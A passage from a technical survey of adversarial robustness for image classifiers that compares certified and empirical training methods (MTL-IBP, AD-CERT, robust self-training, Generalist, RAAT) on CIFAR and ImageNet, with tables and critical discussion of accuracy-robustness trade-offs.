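The benchmark by Mao and colleagues, published at a conference in 2025, retrained the main methods in one codebase with similar tuning effort and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in verified accuracy was only 0.13 points, well within sampling error, although it still had 5.8 points more clean accuracy. At 2/255 it kept a lead of 8.4 points in verified accuracy and 11.3 in clean accuracy. The codebase also allows a share of clean loss alongside the other two terms, which brings λ back as a second weight:

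(1 − λ) · clean + λ · [ (1 − α) · attacked + α · IBP ]

Kaulen and colleagues compared training methods across their whole fronts of clean and verified accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, SABR was generally best at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP had the highest verified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contributed points to the combined front, and the differences were modest. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

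They also tested how much of the front a sweep of α alone can recover. They trained MTL-IBP at 20 values of α from 0.000001 to 1, with the other settings fixed at De Palma and colleagues' choices, and used CROWN as the verifier. Their full search was competitive with this sweep and sometimes better at 2/255. Sweeping a single weight therefore traces a good curve if someone has already done the considerable work of tuning the other settings.

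Two newer methods use a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose outputs or internal features guide the network being trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds to CC-IBP a penalty on the distance between the network's features and the teacher's. Over six runs at 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.83 to 81.59 per cent and verified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 per cent, and both gains were much larger than the noise. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy was clear. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which keeps the fixed α but replaces the attacked loss with a KL divergence from the teacher's clean predictions to the network's attacked ones. As α increased on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, verified accuracy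 again rose and then fell.

| Method | Source | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49%, 55.99% | 48.51%, 35.28% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96%, 64.11% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
| CC-Dist (CC-IBP with a teacher) | De Palma | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% |

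At 8/255, the verified accuracies differ by less than a point and are still well below SortNet's 40.39 per cent. At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest verified accuracy and SABR the highest clean accuracy. The rankings still depend on who tunes the methods. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its verified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80 per cent, nearly five points below the figure De Palma reported.

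The time limit also affects how many images count as verified, because the proof must finish within it. De Palma and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds per image, Mao and colleagues 1,000, and De Palma's 2026 paper 600. Kaulen and colleagues took 1,311 hours to verify the MTL-IBP front at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the same networks on the front, so a short limit may be enough for comparing methods. Proving robustness for as many images as possible is harder. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 60 problems built from six MTL-IBP networks. Kaulen proposed these problems because verification has become a major bottleneck for this kind of training.

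## What moves the whole curve

Changing λ or the training radius moves a model along an accuracy–robustness curve, so clean accuracy usually falls as robust accuracy rises. Across published models, though, the two tend to rise together. In VanillaBench, Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary networks, the ten most robust models on each of the four benchmarks have higher average clean accuracy than the full set. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top ten average 93.65 per cent and the full set averages 87.49 per cent. The leading models must be on better curves than the rest because of more data, larger or different networks, or better training methods.

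The best evidence that a new method moves the whole accuracy–robustness curve comes from testing it and the older method across a range of trade-off settings under the same strong attack. A gain in both clean and robust accuracy at a single setting is weaker evidence, but it shows one point above the old curve if the older method was well tuned.

### Labels from an ordinary network

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrows as the labelled training set grows. Labels are expensive, but unlabelled images are plentiful. Robust self-training uses them in two steps:

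1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images, and use its predictions to label the unlabelled ones.
2. Train a new network on both sets with a weighted sum of clean and robust losses.

The new network has to give the same answers as the ordinary network on the unlabelled images, both with and without an attack. The summed loss still has to balance clean and robust loss, so λ can be swept with the extra data included.

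Raghunathan and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear regression problem. The labels have no noise, there are more coefficients than training examples, and the attacker's changes never alter the correct answer. The true coefficients therefore have zero error with or without an attack, so the problem doesn't force a trade-off. One can still appear because many sets of coefficients fit the training data, and the usual rule is to pick the set with the smallest sum of squares.

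A version of their three-feature example shows how. The features are independent with mean zero, and the first two have variances 1 and 5. The true coefficients are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with label 1. An attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to any input, which leaves the correct answer unchanged.

Ordinary training picks the coefficients (0, 0, 1). Adversarial training must also fit the altered input (1, 1, 0), so the first two coefficients have to sum to 1, and the rule sets each to 0.5. This halves the error in the first coefficient but creates one in the second, where errors matter more because that feature varies more.

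Robust self-training must meet the same condition, but it chooses the coefficients whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. The second feature varies a lot across those inputs, so the method mostly changes the first coefficient. The table gives mean squared errors, assuming normally distributed features.

| Training | Coefficients | Clean error | Error under attack |
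|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| Adversarial | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Robust self-training | (0.83, 0.17, 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The result holds for other numbers too. The true coefficients also meet the condition, and the self-trained model is the closest one to the ordinary model that does. If we measure squared distance by the mean squared difference in predictions, Pythagoras's theorem gives

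ordinary model's error = squared distance from ordinary to self-trained model + self-trained model's error

In the example, 1 = 0.83 + 0.17, so the self-trained model's clean error can never exceed the ordinary model's. The allowed changes don't affect the self-trained model's predictions, so its error under attack equals its clean error.

The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs, noiseless labels, and perturbations that don't change the true model's prediction. The last two assumptions fail in the noisy linear regression of Javanmard and colleagues, where a trade-off remains even with unlimited data.

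For images, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10. These are their results for a wide network under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Plain PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 91.8% | 58.5% |
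| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improve PGD and TRADES on both measures. But the plain PGD figures come from Mądry and colleagues' original work, and Rice and colleagues later reached 86.1 per cent clean and 56.8 per cent robust accuracy by stopping PGD training early. Against that result, self-training with PGD adds less than two points of robust accuracy but almost six points of clean accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, the network trained with extra unlabelled images kept 59.53 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, so its robustness is not just a product of a weak attack.

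Extra data reduces the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training but doesn't eliminate it. Ordinary training also benefits from the unlabelled images, so the fair comparison is between ordinary training at 96.4 per cent and adversarial training at 91.8 per cent, both using those images. That gap is 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without them.

The labels from the ordinary network matter too. A method that only required stable predictions on the unlabelled images had 83.2 per cent clean accuracy and 56.5 per cent robust accuracy. When the attacker rotated and shifted images instead of changing pixel values, adversarial training alone raised clean accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8 per cent, and increased robust accuracy from 73.9 to 75.1 per cent.

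### Architecture, size and generated images

*Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced a curve for each of several architectures by training every network at λ = 0.001, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.999.

The clean performance given up for robustness can be measured as the clean loss at the robust end of the curve minus the clean loss at the other end. For a small perturbation radius ε and a smooth loss with one minimum, this difference is roughly proportional to ε², so halving the radius cuts it to about a quarter. The constant of proportionality depends on the curvature of the loss and on how strongly small input changes affect the parameter gradient, and both can differ between architectures.

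On CIFAR-10, deeper and wider versions of VGG, a family of convolutional networks, had higher clean and robust accuracy. But their curves covered a wider range of robust accuracy, so they lost more robustness than small networks did when moving to the clean end. This agrees with the experiment by Mehrabi and colleagues, in which adding hidden units lowered both risks without shortening the curve.

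Deng and colleagues also found that VGG-16 and ResNet-50 had nearly the same maximum robust accuracy despite their different capacities. They take this as evidence that network type matters more than size, but one pair of networks that differ in both can't separate the two effects. The study also predates AutoAttack.

Newer AutoAttack results show a clear effect of network size. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two networks, each trained at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. On CIFAR-10, the wide network at λ = 0.5 had 89.27 per cent clean and 44.81 per cent robust accuracy, better on both measures than the ResNet-18 at either λ = 0.5 (87.34 and 40.06 per cent) or λ = 1 (84.32 and 44.37 per cent). The pattern is less consistent on CIFAR-100, where the wide network at λ = 1 was more robust than the ResNet-18 but had 2.4 points less clean accuracy.

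Many of the most robust recent models combine large networks with generated training images. A diffusion model, which learns to produce new images like those it was trained on, can supply millions of extra examples. These images serve much the same purpose as the unlabelled photographs in robust self-training.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robustness on CIFAR-10 from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. They found that earlier record-holding networks had used computation inefficiently. By dividing computation better between network size and data, they trained a network that reached 73.71 per cent robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record, and 93.68 per cent clean accuracy.

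The plain PGD network in Croce and Hein's tests had 87.14 per cent clean accuracy and 44.04 per cent robust accuracy under the same attack. Gains of 6.5 points in clean accuracy and almost 30 in robust accuracy are far too large to come from a change of λ. But the two models differ in size, data and training recipe, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, so adding data and computation will bring diminishing returns.

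### Averaging two networks as they train

Generalist, the strong baseline in Levi and Kontorovich's experiments, trains two networks with the same architecture, one only on clean images and the other only on attacked ones. After every step, a third network moves a thousandth of the way towards a weighted average of their parameters. From epoch 75 of 120, the first two networks restart from the third one's parameters every five epochs, which keeps them similar enough for averaging to work. Only the third network makes predictions after training.

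Training takes about as much computation as training with the mixed loss, but each network can have its own settings. For the ResNet-18, the clean network starts with a learning rate of 0.1 and the robust one with 0.01.

*Generalist++* also includes a version that trains against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and has no clean network. Each pair of figures is clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

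| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Wide network, CIFAR-10 | Wide network, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed loss, λ = 0.5 | 87.34%, 40.06% | 89.27%, 44.81% | 63.75%, 22.98% |
| Plain PGD, λ = 1 | 84.32%, 44.37% | 87.32%, 46.11% | 57.74%, 25.64% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88%, 40.32% | 87.20%, 49.81% | 61.47%, 21.63% |
| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 89.09%, 46.07% | 91.03%, 52.91% | 66.66%, 26.86% |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 86.94%, 46.24% | 88.10%, 53.29% | 64.85%, 27.29% |

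The version with a clean network beats the mixed loss, plain PGD and TRADES on both measures in every column. This is good evidence that the curve shifts, but weak baselines may exaggerate the shift. The wide network trained with plain PGD has 49.01 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, which is close to what Rice and colleagues measured without early stopping and well below their result with it. Generalist has 56.88 per cent, so stopping the baseline early might remove most of Generalist's lead in robustness, though probably not its lead in clean accuracy.

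In the last row, Generalist beats plain PGD on both measures even without a clean network, which suggests that separating clean from robust training isn't the main source of the robustness gain. Averaging parameters during training probably explains much of that gain. On CIFAR-10, replacing the ℓ2 network with a clean one raises the wide network's clean accuracy by 2.9 points and lowers its robustness by only 0.4.

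The gains on ImageNet are smaller. With a ResNet-50 at 4/255, Generalist raised clean accuracy from 64.02 to 65.48 per cent and robust accuracy from 34.96 to 35.88. With 5,000 test images, each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the robustness gain could be noise.

Wang and colleagues compare Generalist with other methods at single settings and vary the mixing ratio only to choose good defaults. Their bound on the averaged network's error assumes convex losses, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for neural networks. A better test would sweep Generalist's mixing ratio and compare the results with a sweep of λ that uses the same parameter averaging and early stopping.

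### Weaker attacks on vulnerable images

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) adjust the training attack for each image. They call a correctly classified training image a boundary sample if an attack of radius 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius, can change the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, weakening or even removing the training attack on these images barely changed robust accuracy, and weakening it also improved clean accuracy. However, weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

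Using a smaller attack radius for every image would give up useful training on most images to avoid unhelpful attacks on a few. RAAT instead tries a weak attack on each image first. If the weak attack fools the network, the network trains on the weakly attacked image. Otherwise, it trains on the full-strength attack.

RAAT also adds a consistency penalty. During training, RAAT makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The penalty encourages the network's prediction on the blend to match the same blend of its predictions on the two versions before the attack. This is meant to make the network's internal response change gradually as the image changes.

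*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* proposed an earlier method with a similar aim. The paper found that, in adversarially trained networks, successful attacks changed the scores less than failed ones did. It concluded that training had made the network too insensitive to changes in the images it still got wrong. But the measurement alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because images near the decision boundary need only a small change in scores to be misclassified.

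The table gives RAAT's results as clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an older method that penalizes differences between predictions on two attacked versions of the same image.

| Dataset and network | Plain PGD | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92%, 46.74% | 83.42%, 47.72% | 83.69%, 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 87.49%, 50.96% | 86.90%, 50.83% | 87.54%, 51.76% |
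| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56%, 25.02% | 58.53%, 25.39% | 58.53%, 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 59.95%, 27.27% | 60.84%, 27.74% | 59.89%, 27.81% |

With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT improves on plain PGD by 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robustness, both well outside the variation between seeds. It leads Cons-AT by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, little more than one standard error on each measure. Switching from the ResNet-18 to the wide network improves plain PGD by 4.6 and 4.2 points, so network size has a much larger effect than RAAT.

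Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger method that already averages parameters. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09 to 82.76 per cent and robust accuracy from 50.72 to 51.65. In the same comparison, plain PGD with parameter averaging reached 83.50 per cent clean and 49.89 per cent robust accuracy, though on a slightly different ResNet. Its robust accuracy is two points higher than that of basic RAAT, with almost the same clean accuracy, which again suggests that averaging accounts for a good part of recent gains.

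All of RAAT's comparisons are between single points. Wang and colleagues varied the weight on the consistency penalty but reported only its effect on robustness, so those runs don't provide a curve.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) adversarially trains only the 5 per cent of a pretrained network's parameters with the largest gradients under attack, to preserve the network's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, an image transformer, this beat LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning with few trainable parameters, by 3.0 points in clean accuracy and 2.8 points in accuracy under PGD attack. It also produced a more robust network than training all the parameters.

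They argue that robustness is concentrated in these parameters. In a fully trained robust network, setting the top 5 per cent to zero cut accuracy under PGD from 43.60 to 3.70 per cent, while zeroing a random 5 per cent left it at 39.48. But clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04 to 29.82 per cent, so the network needs these parameters for ordinary classification too. The gain over LoRA on both measures is promising, but LoRA is a restricted form of training and the comparison covers only one setting.

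### The remaining cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel's benchmark covers 186 robust models from RobustBench and compares 184 of them with published clean accuracies of ordinary networks. For 94 of these, Bunzel found no figure for the same architecture and used one for a related architecture instead. The table shows how much lower the robust models' clean accuracy is on average, along with the clean and robust accuracy of the most robust model on each benchmark.

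| Benchmark | Robust models | Mean deficit, all matches | Mean deficit, exact matches | Most robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) | 93.6%, 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) | 95.51%, 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) | 75.13%, 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) | 78.80%, 62.12% |

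The 17.5-point deficit on CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies that the stand-in has 95.34 per cent accuracy. That is its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 80.75 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, only 5.6 points above the robust model. The average over exact matches avoids this problem but covers just ten models.

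Other features of the benchmark make the accuracy lost to robustness look too small. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional training data, which can also improve an ordinary network, as the self-training results showed. Some stand-ins are much smaller than the robust models they are compared with. The ordinary accuracies also come from different training recipes, so part of each deficit may not come from robustness.

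The averages also include many old models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mean clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 84.56 per cent in 2020 to 93.16 in 2023, then fell to 91.42 in 2024. The clean accuracy of the ten most robust models is about two points below the 95 to 96 per cent that Bunzel lists for ordinary wide networks, and almost six points below the 99.50 per cent of the best ordinary classifier.

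When Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. On all four benchmarks, the most robust model used MeanSparse, a step applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Adding it to the CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. RobustBench lists each model at only one setting, so it doesn't show whether the gain would persist at higher clean accuracies.
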